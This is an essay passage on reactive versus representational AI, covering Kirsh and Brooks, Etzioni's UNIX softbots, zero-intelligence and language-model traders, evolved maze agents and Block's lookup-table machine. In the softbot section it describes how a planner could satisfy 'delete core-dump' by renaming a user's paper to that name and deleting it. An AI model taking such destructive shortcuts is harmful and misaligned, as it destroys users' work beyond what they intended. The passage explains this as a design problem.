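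Kirsh's first example from perception is a creature that backs out of a dead end. To retrace its steps, it has to recognise from behind the objects it passed from the front. It can leave marks along the way, as some animals do with scent, but where marks are impractical it needs a record of the scene that doesn't depend on its viewpoint. Grasping poses a similar problem, since the right grip depends on an object's shape, weight, hardness and smoothness. A table listing a grip for every combination would be enormous, and the obvious alternative is to estimate properties such as the centre of mass and work out a grip from them. These estimates are representations, though Kirsh doesn't count them as concepts.

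On learning, Kirsh asks whether a robot that picks up Coke cans could also pick up a coffee cup. If its hand module responds to a streak of red and a shiny curved surface, it has nothing to transfer, because the cup shares almost none of those details. The two objects are alike only in a more abstract description, as things of a certain size that a hand can close around.

His examples of control are choosing a midnight snack and repairing a radio. A robot in Brooks's style would open the refrigerator and choose according to its strongest current need. That works when it only has to choose between satisfying hunger and thirst. It fails when taste, diet, comfort and appearance all count, or when the best choice is to skip breakfast in favour of a five-course lunch, because the robot then has to compare options, including some that aren't in the refrigerator. When the standard fixes fail, a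 radio repairman reasons about what inside the radio could cause the fault. A robot that responds to failure by switching to a simpler behaviour has only a few things to try. Its designer could add a state for every possible fault and fix, but would need concepts to generate them.

These examples vary in strength. The friend on crutches requires internal state, for the same reason that no reactive agent could do the desert ant's job. But Brooks's state machines do have state, and Kirsh accepts that they can handle a future that follows simply from the present. He objects that the number of states explodes when the future branches. The table of grips is also possible in principle, but it would be too long. Much of the reply is therefore that an agent organised around concepts can have a short description where an agent without them needs an impossibly long one.

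Brooks's stock response to lists of things his robots couldn't do appears in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. He says that nobody faults a medical program for being unable to climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. Brooks could reasonably ask for more time, but Kirsh had given reasons to expect the difficulty to grow with the task. Brooks admitted that he could not yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and added that the same was true of traditional AI. He also listed getting more than about a dozen behaviour modules to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

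Kirsh did not think that concepts had to be sentence-like symbols. He left room for a compromise, which neither side was building at the time, in which an architecture could in principle have everything that concepts provide without any parts that an engineer could identify as symbols. A large neural network might therefore have concepts in his sense, although nobody wrote them in.

### Etzioni: robots made of software

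In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. An operating system or a database is also a real environment. Experiments there are cheaper and avoid problems of perception and movement that Etzioni regarded as hard but peripheral. He thought Brooks's robots were drawing the field toward those problems and away from its core.

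His group built what they called a softbot, a program that acts by typing commands into the UNIX operating system. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe one named Rodney. It uses some commands, such as those that rename or compress files, to act on its environment, and others, such as the one that lists a directory, to sense it. A user could tell it to announce any new bulletin-board post containing the word "bicycle", or to compress at midnight every file above ten megabytes that nobody had modified for more than a week. Unlike what the paper calls a "Brooksian Creature", the softbot has explicit goals, a planner and a central store of beliefs.

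Brooks's objections to central models apply to software too. No program can know every file on every connected machine, and users keep logging in and renaming things, so the softbot's beliefs are always incomplete and often out of date. Etzioni and his co-authors kept the model but allowed statements in it to be unknown as well as true or false. The planner alternates between planning and looking up information.

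This required the planner to distinguish between conditions to bring about and things to find out without changing them. Suppose the softbot has to delete a file called core-dump. If it treats "there is a file named core-dump" as a condition to bring about, it can rename somebody's paper to core-dump and then delete the paper. Brooks's robots never had to make this distinction. Herbert could not make the softbot's mistake because it never had a goal that it could satisfy in the wrong way.

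The softbot supports Etzioni's claim that software can pose real problems for an agent. It is weaker evidence that agents need representations, because building an agent with a planner and a model doesn't show that it needed them. Brooks was also not persuaded that an agent can do without a body. In the interview *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he defines a robot as a physical machine made of metal, "not a soft-bot". He had argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that an agent's symbols have no meaning without a physical connection to the world, a view that has returned in arguments over whether language models understand anything.

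### The Roomba, and Brooks on language models

Brooks's laboratory moved on from insect-like robots to Cog, a robot with human proportions. His ideas reached homes through iRobot, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists among the companies he started. The early versions of its Roomba vacuum cleaner, on sale from 2002, crossed a room in spirals and straight lines, turned when they bumped into something, and kept no map. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to map the floor as it cleaned, and from 2018 it sold models that stored the floor plan between runs, so an owner could send the machine to clean the kitchen. A robot that bumps its way around will eventually clean most of a room, but it can't sense the kitchen from the hall, and Kirsh had named goals beyond the reach of the senses as a case where sensing could not replace an internal model. The newer machines still respond directly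 to stairs and bumps, as Brooks's lowest layers did.

Brooks (2026) writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The early robots, which had no map, showed that a simple reactive product could be useful, and the later ones showed that customers got more from a robot with a stored map. Neither fact is much evidence for or against his hypothesis about people.

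In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that the key paper for it already existed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts both predictions as correct, since language models won general acceptance in 2023 and rest on a paper from 2017, but he says he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. In March 2025 he predicted that, in the period to 2036, models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be the key to using language models without annoyance, danger or stupidity. He also expects people to surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", mostly of kinds not yet invented, and expects companies to compete over that mechanism.

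His forecasts give a better idea of what he thinks is missing. In the later 2026 post he still predicts that no AI system will have "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse before 2030. He means a system for which no day is a repeat of another, whereas he says every day is a repeat for all current systems. Herbert, which had three seconds of memory, would not have met this standard. Brooks also expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He says no laboratory has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture.

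## Traders who bid at random

A trader's environment consists mostly of rules and other traders. Economists long assumed that markets work well because each trader tries to make as much money as possible. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people in small laboratory markets soon reach the price where supply equals demand, even though none of them knows that price. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, ran the same kind of market with programs that named prices at random.

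Sunder (2023) describes the origin of these traders in *The importance of structural rationality*. After the press blamed trading programs for the 1987 stock-market crash, he began teaching a course on them at Carnegie Mellon. His students wanted their programs to compete against one of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote a strategy that took one line of code. It did so well that they spent months looking for a bug, but none of the many they found changed the result.

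### The experiment

In a double auction, buyers call out bids while sellers call out asks. Other buyers can raise the best bid and other sellers can undercut the best ask until the two meet. The trade then takes place at whichever of the two prices came first, and the bidding starts again.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes markets of twelve traders, split into buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a private value for each unit of an unnamed good, and each seller had a private cost. A buyer who paid 80 for a unit worth 100 to them earned 20. In some markets the traders were graduate business students, who traded for four minutes at a time. In the others the traders were programs, and for 30 seconds a computer repeatedly picked one at random to make an offer.

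The simplest programs drew a whole number between 1 and 200, with every number equally likely. A second group was also forbidden to trade at a loss, so a buyer drew only numbers up to its value and a seller only numbers from its cost upward. Both kinds were even simpler internally than Braitenberg's carts, which responded to light, because they did not respond to anything the other traders did.

| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices |
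|---|---|---|
| Business students | Close to 99% | Settled quickly near the equilibrium |
| Random, no trading at a loss | Close to 99% | Varied much more, but ended each period near the equilibrium |
| Random, no such rule | Around 90% | Did not settle |

*Allocative efficiency* is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible. Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 7. The price of a trade doesn't affect the total, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. The total is largest when the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 3 and 5, for a gain of 18 − 8 = 10. The remaining buyer and seller should not trade, because the good is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 7.

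If the traders pair off haphazardly, the buyer at 10 might pay 9 to the seller at 7, the buyer at 8 pay 6 to the seller at 5, and the buyer at 6 pay 4 to the seller at 3. Each trade gains 3, so the total is 9 and the efficiency is 90%. Traders who refuse losses and keep trading until no profitable trade is left can't do worse than this, because either all six trade and the total is 9, or the buyer at 6 and the seller at 7 don't trade and the total is 10.

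### Where the intelligence sits

Random traders without the rule against losses would also make 9 in this market, because everyone would eventually trade. The rule matters far more if the last buyer values the good at 1 and the last seller's cost is 12. Traders who refuse losses then make the full 10, because neither of these two can find a partner. If everyone trades, the total is 19 − 20 = −1. The 90% that Gode and Sunder's unconstrained traders achieved therefore depends heavily on the supply and demand they were given.

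The auction's rules account for much of the remaining efficiency. If a seller with a cost of 0 and a buyer with a value of 1 each name a random price between 0 and 1, the bid is at least as high as the ask half the time, so a single round has an expected efficiency of 50%. Letting them try again raises this, since the chance that they still haven't traded after five rounds is 1 in 32.

Giving the good to the highest bidder also helps. Suppose one unit is for sale at no cost, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at β, a number between 0 and 1. Each bids at random up to their own value, so the best bid from the crowd is almost exactly β. The keen buyer outbids it with probability 1 − β, for a gain of 1, and otherwise someone in the crowd gets the unit, for a gain of β. The expected efficiency is

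(1 − β) · 1 + β · β = 1 − β + β²

Efficiency is lowest at β = ½, where it is 75%. If β is small, the crowd rarely wins, and if β is close to 1, little is lost when they do. Handing the unit to a random member of the crowd would give an efficiency close to β, which can be almost zero. Sunder puts the lower limit at 75% for a market with these rules and 81% when sellers can make offers as well. The rules make larger losses less likely, even though no trader weighs the size of a possible loss against its probability.

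Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the ban instead describes how the traders behave, and that trader behaviour therefore accounts for part of the efficiency. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop a buyer with enough money from paying more than the good is worth to her, because nobody else knows what it is worth to her.

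They are right about where the rule belongs. This does little to weaken the argument from interaction, since the rule only compares two numbers. Gode and Sunder helped the programs more by giving them one of those numbers, the exact worth of each unit to the program. A person deciding whether to buy a house has to work out what it is worth to them, which may be most of the thinking involved.

### What the random traders got wrong

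Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. In their simulations the standard deviation of prices within a period was typically 8.53, against 1.70 for human traders. Prices narrow during a period because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first, but each new period starts with prices as widely spread as at the start of the last. Ladley notes that over successive days the human traders' profits moved slightly closer to what theory predicts, while the random traders' did not. Gode and Sunder attribute the difference to memory or strategy.

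The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found a more basic problem. Their paper *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price, by a predictable amount. Cliff (2008) explains in *Market-Based Systems* that trades can happen only where the range of random bids overlaps the range of random asks. The average price therefore depends on the shape of the overlap, and matches the equilibrium price only if the overlap is symmetrical around that price.

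Suppose seven sellers each have a cost of 50 and six buyers each value the good at 150. One seller must go without a sale and would undercut any price above 50, so the equilibrium price is 50. Random sellers ask between 50 and 200, and random buyers bid between 0 and 150. Their trades fall anywhere between 50 and 150, with an average near 100. All six buyers still get the good, each trade yields a total gain of 100, and the market is fully efficient. Cliff and Bruten's objection therefore refutes the claim about prices but weakens the claim about efficiency much less.

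They fixed this with a trader called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence plus". Each ZIP seller asks for its cost plus a profit margin, which it adjusts gradually as it watches the market. If a trade happens at or above its asking price, it raises the margin, since it could have asked for more. If a rival undercuts it, or another seller accepts a bid below its price, it lowers the margin. Buyers do the reverse. A seller with a cost of 50 who is asking 80 and sees a trade at 100 might close 30% of the gap and ask 86 next time, ignoring some smoothing and small random changes. In the market with seven sellers, those still waiting for a buyer keep cutting their margins, which pulls prices down toward 50.

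ZIP traders came significantly closer to the human data. Each has very little internal state, only a profit margin and a record of its recent adjustments, yet they still beat people in a 2001 experiment at IBM. Cliff reports that ZIP traders averaged 1.03 and humans 0.88 on a measure where 1 is the profit a trader would make at the equilibrium price.

Simple trading strategies can beat more elaborate ones. Todd Kaplan's "sniper" won a Santa Fe Institute tournament of more than 30 programs, including some that learned or made statistical forecasts. It waits until bids and asks are close together, an unusually good price appears or time is running out, and then takes the deal. But it depends on other traders to find the price, and does badly against copies of itself.

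### Memory in the market and on the ground

A market can also store some information for its traders. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade canceled all standing offers. Ladley describes later simulations by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz in which random traders used an order book, a list that keeps unfilled offers until someone accepts or withdraws them. Prices became steadier as the book grew from one entry to six, although the traders still had no memory.

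Ant colonies use the ground in the same way. Unlike the solitary desert ant, many species recruit nestmates to food with chemical trails. The biologists Claire Detrain and Jean-Louis Deneubourg have studied the rules individual ants follow. A black garden ant that drinks its fill from a drop of sugar water lays a trail on its way home. If the drop runs out first, it keeps searching. Nestmates follow the trail, and those that feed well add to it. No ant measures the drop or compares it with others, yet the colony sends its workers to the larger supplies.

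The trail gets stronger through positive feedback. As Théraulaz, in *The organization of traffic in ant colonies*, puts it, the more ants use a trail, the more attractive it becomes. Deneubourg and colleagues fitted a formula to Argentine ants crossing a forked bridge. If A ants have already taken the left branch and B the right, the next ant goes left with a probability of about

(20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)

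After six ants have gone left and four right, the next ant goes left with a probability of 0.54, which is close to even. After 80 have gone left and 20 right, the probability is 0.86. Small early accidents therefore grow into a firm collective choice, which can be a bad one. If a shorter branch opens after 80 ants have used the old one, the next ant still takes the old branch with a probability of 0.96. Colonies following this simple rule are often capable, but they have no way to revise a choice.

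### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently put language models into markets like these, which lets them test whether smarter traders produce better markets. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models trading an asset in a laboratory market mostly kept its price close to its underlying value, whereas people in such markets tend to produce bubbles and crashes.

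Language models have done less well in double auctions. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers over five rounds. Each model traded with copies of itself in ten runs of the market. None of the markets fully converged. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best, with efficiency rising from 79% in the first round to 91% in the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 72% and GPT-5.4 at 67%. Even GPT-5.4 mini's prices in the last round were about three times as spread out as those of Smith's human traders.

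GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents held out for better prices. They improved their offers by one cent at a time and would not accept a deal until bids and asks had almost met, so the round often ended before they reached one. They made between two and four trades a round on average, when six would have been efficient. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, and they warn that they did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size.

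In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) found the opposite ranking in a smaller market with four buyers and four sellers. Each agent had one turn per period to accept an offer, make one or pass. He also ran a call market, in which everyone submits a sealed price and a fixed procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.

| Model | Double auction | Call market |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 98% |
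| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 100% |

GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini under both sets of rules, so the two studies reached different conclusions on whether stronger models do better. The number of turns may explain part of this discrepancy, because an agent with only one turn can't bargain in one-cent steps. Changing the auction rules made far more difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash than replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini did in either market.

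Neither study ran random traders in the same markets, which would have been the natural control, but their performance in Chupilkin's market can be partly calculated. His buyers' values were 100, 90, 70 and 50 and his sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the largest possible total gain was 120. Traders who refuse losses and continue until no profitable trade is left must make at least 85, or 71% of the maximum, however they pair off. Gemini's agents made 35% in the double auction, but they had only one turn each and so had far less opportunity to finish trading.

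## Evolved agents on tasks that need memory

Ant trails and order books store information for many agents at once. Experiments in a maze used to test short-term memory show that a single robot can also store information outside itself.

### The corridor

A robot drives up a corridor that ends in a T-junction. On the way it passes a lamp, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The lamp is out of sight by the time the robot reaches the junction, where it has to turn toward the side the lamp was on.

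At the junction, a reactive robot gets the same sensor reading wherever the lamp was, so it can only be right half the time, whether it always turns left or picks a side at random. Kim, in *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, used simulated evolution to find controllers for this task. A program scored a population of random controllers, replaced the worst with altered copies of the best, and repeated this for 100 generations. Reactive controllers scored 50%, and controllers with two internal states, which is one bit of memory, could score 100%. One of these starts in a state for turning right at the junction. A lamp on the right has no effect, and a lamp on the left switches it to a state for turning left.

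Kim's simulation moved the robot straight up the corridor whatever its controller did. A robot that can steer doesn't need the bit. If it sees a lamp on the left, it can move to the left wall and follow it around the corner, and otherwise it can follow the right wall. This robot also scores 100%, although it acts only on what it senses at each moment, because its position in the corridor records where the lamp was. In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme (2002) found that simulated robots could evolve a similar strategy. Their robots could change their own connections during a run, but the one they describe in the basic maze never did. It followed the left wall if the lamp was on the left, and otherwise turned right when it reached the far wall of the junction.

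### When the environment can hold the memory

To store the bit in its position, the robot must respond to the lamp while it can still see it, and the resulting difference in position must last until the junction, where the robot must be able to sense it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version of the maze that rules this out. After the first square, the agent senses only that it is in the corridor, and it can't store the bit by keeping to one side because the corridor has no separate sides. A correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1, so an agent with no memory averages at most 1.95 points per run.

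The environment also needs enough room to store the information. Suppose the robot passes ten lamps and then has to make ten turns to match. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so it would need 1,024 distinguishable positions across the corridor, about a millimetre apart if the corridor is a metre wide. Ten internal switches would hold the same information, and so would ten marks on the floor, if the robot could make them and its route took it back past them. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back uses its text as outside memory, like the marks on the floor.

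Kim measured how much internal memory a robot needs when it can't steer. In harder versions of the maze it passes two lamps.

| What decides the turn | Internal states needed |
|---|---|
| The side of a single lamp | 2 |
| The side of the later of two lamps | 2 |
| The side of the earlier of two lamps | 3 |
| The arrangement of both lamps | 4 |

If the later lamp matters, the controller can overwrite its memory of each lamp with the next. If the earlier lamp matters, it needs an extra state for having seen no lamp yet, because otherwise it can't tell the first lamp from the second. The last task needed only three states when Kim let each state set its own threshold for how bright a light had to be, so better use of the sensors replaced some of the memory.

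Internal memory can also make an agent perform worse. One three-state controller that had evolved without sensor noise solved the single-lamp maze every time, but succeeded in only 88% of runs after Kim added noise, because false readings pushed it into the wrong state. Makarov Slizneva, Castellanos and Velarde (2006), in *Simple Agents Benefit Only From Simple Brains*, found that short-term memory was essential for a robot avoiding obstacles. A robot without memory usually did better when there were no obstacles or its life was very short.

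Agents can also rely partly on their bodies and partly on memory. In Ziemke and Thieme's hardest maze, the robot passed two lamps and then had to turn toward the side of the first and, at a second junction, away from the side of the second. It changed its internal connections once per run, and in three of the four lamp arrangements a wall triggered the change. When the first lamp was on the left, for example, the robot turned around in the corridor until it faced a wall, which triggered a switch to following the left-hand side. Ziemke and Thieme doubt that this memory represents the lamp, since it determines what the robot will do without recording what it saw. The same doubt applies to Kim's two-state controller. "The lamp was on the left" and "turn left at the end" describe the same state equally well, because the robot has only one use for the information.

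### What a trace can save

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of memory outside the agent. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some earlier observation was made. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows that she once saw that page unfolded. They prove that if a history of observations contains an artifact, we can drop at least one observation from the history without losing information about what comes next.

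They also ran experiments in which agents learned by trial and error to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The experiments varied the length of the agents' description, measured by the number of adjustable weights in the policy. They did not vary internal state, because the agents acted only on what they currently saw. The simpler type of agent needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal when nothing on the floor guided it. Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did better than agents with 64 weights that could not.

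However, a ready-made path to the goal gives the agent information it never had. The fairer test let agents leave their own fading trail. The trail usually helped, but the evidence that it could make up for a smaller policy was convincing at only one size, 256 weights.

### Representation-hungry problems

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing*, replied to researchers who thought cognitive science could largely do without internal representations. They argued that the robots and models these researchers relied on dealt with things that were present to the senses. Other problems are *representation-hungry*, meaning they concern absent, past or abstract things. A jay that returns for seeds it buried last month is dealing with something both past and out of sight. Sorting valuable objects from worthless ones is abstract, because a coin, a painting and a signed letter share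 no look or smell that marks them as valuable.

By this definition the corridor is representation-hungry, since the correct turn depends on a lamp that the robot can no longer see. Yet a reactive robot can solve it by positioning itself so that the wall beside it indicates which way to turn. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, similarly attributes the success of such agents to the fact that their movements partly determine what they sense next. This is Kirsh's trade of representation for control. An agent can make the trade only if it has a chance to prepare, and it can't prepare for every question it might face, so Clark and Toribio's argument is strongest for abstract properties and for events that have not happened yet.

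### The price of having no memory

If an agent can't rearrange the problem in this way, its losses can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, with an example that we can picture as two identical-looking rooms. Each room has buttons A and B. One button gives the agent a reward of R and moves it to the other room, while the other gives it a penalty of R and leaves it where it is. The buttons' roles are swapped between the rooms.

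Suppose R is 1 and rewards are discounted by 10% per step. An agent that can tell the rooms apart receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10.

| Policy | Total value |
|---|---|
| Press the right button for each room | 10 |
| Alternate between A and B | 8 or 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 0 on average |
| Always press the same button | −8 or −10 |

An agent that always presses A collects at most one reward before it gets stuck in the room where A gives a penalty. To alternate, it only needs to remember which button it pressed last. Its current room depends on that press, since a successful press always moves it, but the rooms look the same, so it can't use this information. The gaps in the table grow in proportion to R, so the loss from having no memory can be arbitrarily large.

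This is a worst case. Singh and colleagues proposed looking for good random policies without memory, because working out the hidden state of the environment takes a lot of computation and usually relies on strong assumptions, such as knowing how many states there are. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that policies without memory perform fairly well in many tasks where the agent sees only part of its environment, although finding the best one is computationally intractable in general.

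### Catching and avoiding blocks

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, asked whether evolution would produce representations if nobody specified what an agent should remember. They thought Brooks's approach had stalled because it did not use representations.

Their agent moves along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join up. A block two or four squares wide falls toward it, moving one square sideways for every square down. The agent must catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and can move one square left or right at each step. It has four upward-looking sensors, two on each side of a blind gap two squares wide. If only the two left sensors fire, they may be detecting a small block or part of a large one. If no sensor fires, a small block may be hidden in the gap. A single reading also can't show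 which way a block is moving, so the agent has to combine readings from at least two moments. Marstaller and colleagues report that the agent can't solve the task without memory.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. In the artificial neural networks, each internal node holds a number between −1 and 1, which is a weighted sum of its inputs squashed into that range. In the *Markov brains*, every node is on or off, and logic gates set it from the states of up to four other nodes, using a small lookup table. Evolution could change the connections in both kinds, along with the weights in the neural networks and the tables in the Markov brains. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 100 networks per generation for 10,000 generations. They tested every network on all 80 combinations of starting position,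 size and direction, and scored it by the fraction it got right.

To measure representation, they asked how much the inside of a network reveals about the environment beyond what its sensors reveal at that moment. They described the environment E by four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, how big it is and which way it is moving. If S is the state of the sensors, M the state of the internal and motor nodes, and H the uncertainty in bits, their measure is equivalent to

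R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

If only the left sensors are firing, and small and large blocks are equally likely to cause this, the sensors leave one bit of uncertainty about the block's size. A node that has kept track of the size removes that uncertainty and adds one bit to R at that moment. A node that copies a sensor adds nothing, so a camera scores zero however detailed its pictures are.

Average score and R rose over the generations in both the Markov brains and the neural networks, and the Markov brains ended higher on both measures. The Markov brains evolved a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 cases right. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

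Other measurements suggest that the Markov brains used what they stored. As they evolved, their movements became harder to predict from the immediately preceding sensor readings, so the movements depended increasingly on something inside the brains. Their internal states also carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the present, and it takes about two steps to see which way a block is moving.

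The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that adding up weighted inputs makes it hard for these networks to form memories. But to calculate R, they rounded each internal value to on or off. They argue that this introduces no bias, yet rounding can only discard information, so the networks may have represented more than R measured. In an earlier experiment, their neural networks with a fixed layout improved while R stayed roughly constant, so performance can improve without R rising, at least short of a perfect score.

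Evolved agents don't always store the memory internally, either. *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, an abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, describes agents that Randall Beer and Paul Williams evolved to watch two objects fall in turn and catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. Some of the resulting strategies were largely disembodied, while others depended strongly on the agent's body.

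The block experiment is good evidence that selection for performance alone can produce representations in a task where the agent's present view is ambiguous and it has to remember something to succeed. It is much weaker evidence about larger agents. Each network practised on the same 80 cases that determined its score, so the experiment could not show whether what any of them had learned would work with a block of a new size or speed. The task also did not require a world model, since keeping track of one block's size and direction was enough.

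R may not carry over to very large networks. Marstaller and colleagues expect it to work for any cognitive system, but they calculated it by recording how often each combination of states occurred, which is practical for sixteen nodes. A very large network might never be in the same state twice. Each state would then occur alongside only one state of the environment, and R would reach its maximum even if the network made no use of the information.

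## A machine that looks up every reply

A stored list of the right move for every sequence of sensor readings would have scored perfectly on Marstaller and colleagues' 80 cases and fitted in a small file. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a machine that used such a list for conversation. It could reply sensibly for an hour to anything anyone typed, but in his view it would have no intelligence at all.

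### The definition Block attacks

By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness. He is attacking the idea that intelligence is only a way of behaving. The crudest version of that idea equates intelligence with passing Turing's test, which makes it depend on who the judge is. A sharp judge might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style, and a gullible one might accept a program like Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Block therefore drops the judge and asks only whether the replies are sensible. He grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without mentioning thought.

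Block settles on what he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, on which intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. He refers to a capacity rather than a tendency because an intelligent person who is paralysed, or who acts stupid to gain some advantage, still has the capacity to reply sensibly. This conception also escapes a standard argument against behaviourism, which is that pain must be more than pain behaviour because an actor could imitate pain perfectly without feeling any. It is hard to see how anyone could imitate intelligence perfectly without having it, but Block's machine is meant to do so.

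### The list and the tree

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations two people could type in that time is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a very large team with a very large grant listing every one of these conversations in which at least one party's contributions make sense. The standard is loose enough that a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the other party has typed "Let's see you talk nonsense". To make the replies convincing, the team gives the machine a personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha, and works out what she might type.

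The machine itself is very simple. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

In another version, the team stores the conversations as a tree. It writes one reply to each sentence the judge could open with. Under each reply, it draws a branch for every sentence the judge could say next, writes one reply to each, and so on. If the judge could choose among only ten remarks at each turn, and the conversation lasted two turns, the tree would contain 10 + 100 = 110 replies. The tree stores each opening once instead of repeating it for every possible continuation, as the list does.

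Either machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so both are intelligent on the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thinks they have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This second claim, psychologism, implies that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet differ in their internal information processing in a way that makes one fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

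The example does not depend on typing. Suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures exist, so only finitely many sequences of them fit into a given time, and a team could in principle list a response to each. Such eyes would be no reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. Block concludes that the same method could make a robot act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation.

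### Relays and echoes

One objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones plays Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way throughout. The grandmasters are playing each other, and Jones got the trick from a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops admiring his chess without changing what they mean by intelligence, because the ordinary concept already allows that a performance may merely copy someone else's.

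A two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end also gives sensible replies. But the radio has no capacity of its own to produce them, since the person has to hear each question before answering it. Block's machine does have that capacity, because its programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything and never learn what the judge said. The machine therefore meets the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, unlike the radio.

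Block thinks a machine designed by people could still be intelligent. If engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, it could find answers that none of them had thought of, and the intelligence would be its own. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation and recorded it. Block's verdict on the lookup machine doesn't depend on people having written its list, however. He thinks a machine with the same list that came into being by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary.

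Block takes care to keep psychologism from becoming a demand that every mind work as ours does. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian thinking uses quite different mechanisms from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. His argument requires only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, not that all intelligent beings share one kind, which he doubts. He suggests that intelligence needs some minimal "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems, and says he wishes he could be more specific. He thinks his argument can do without the details, just as we could reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

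This makes Block's conclusion much weaker than those of other defenders of internal organisation. Kirsh argued that intelligent agents need concepts, but Block's example doesn't show that they need either concepts or a world model.

### How large the table would be

To estimate how many hour-long conversations are possible, Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it holds only one reply to each sentence the judge types. If the judge types half the sentences, the tree has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches at the bottom, still far too many to build.

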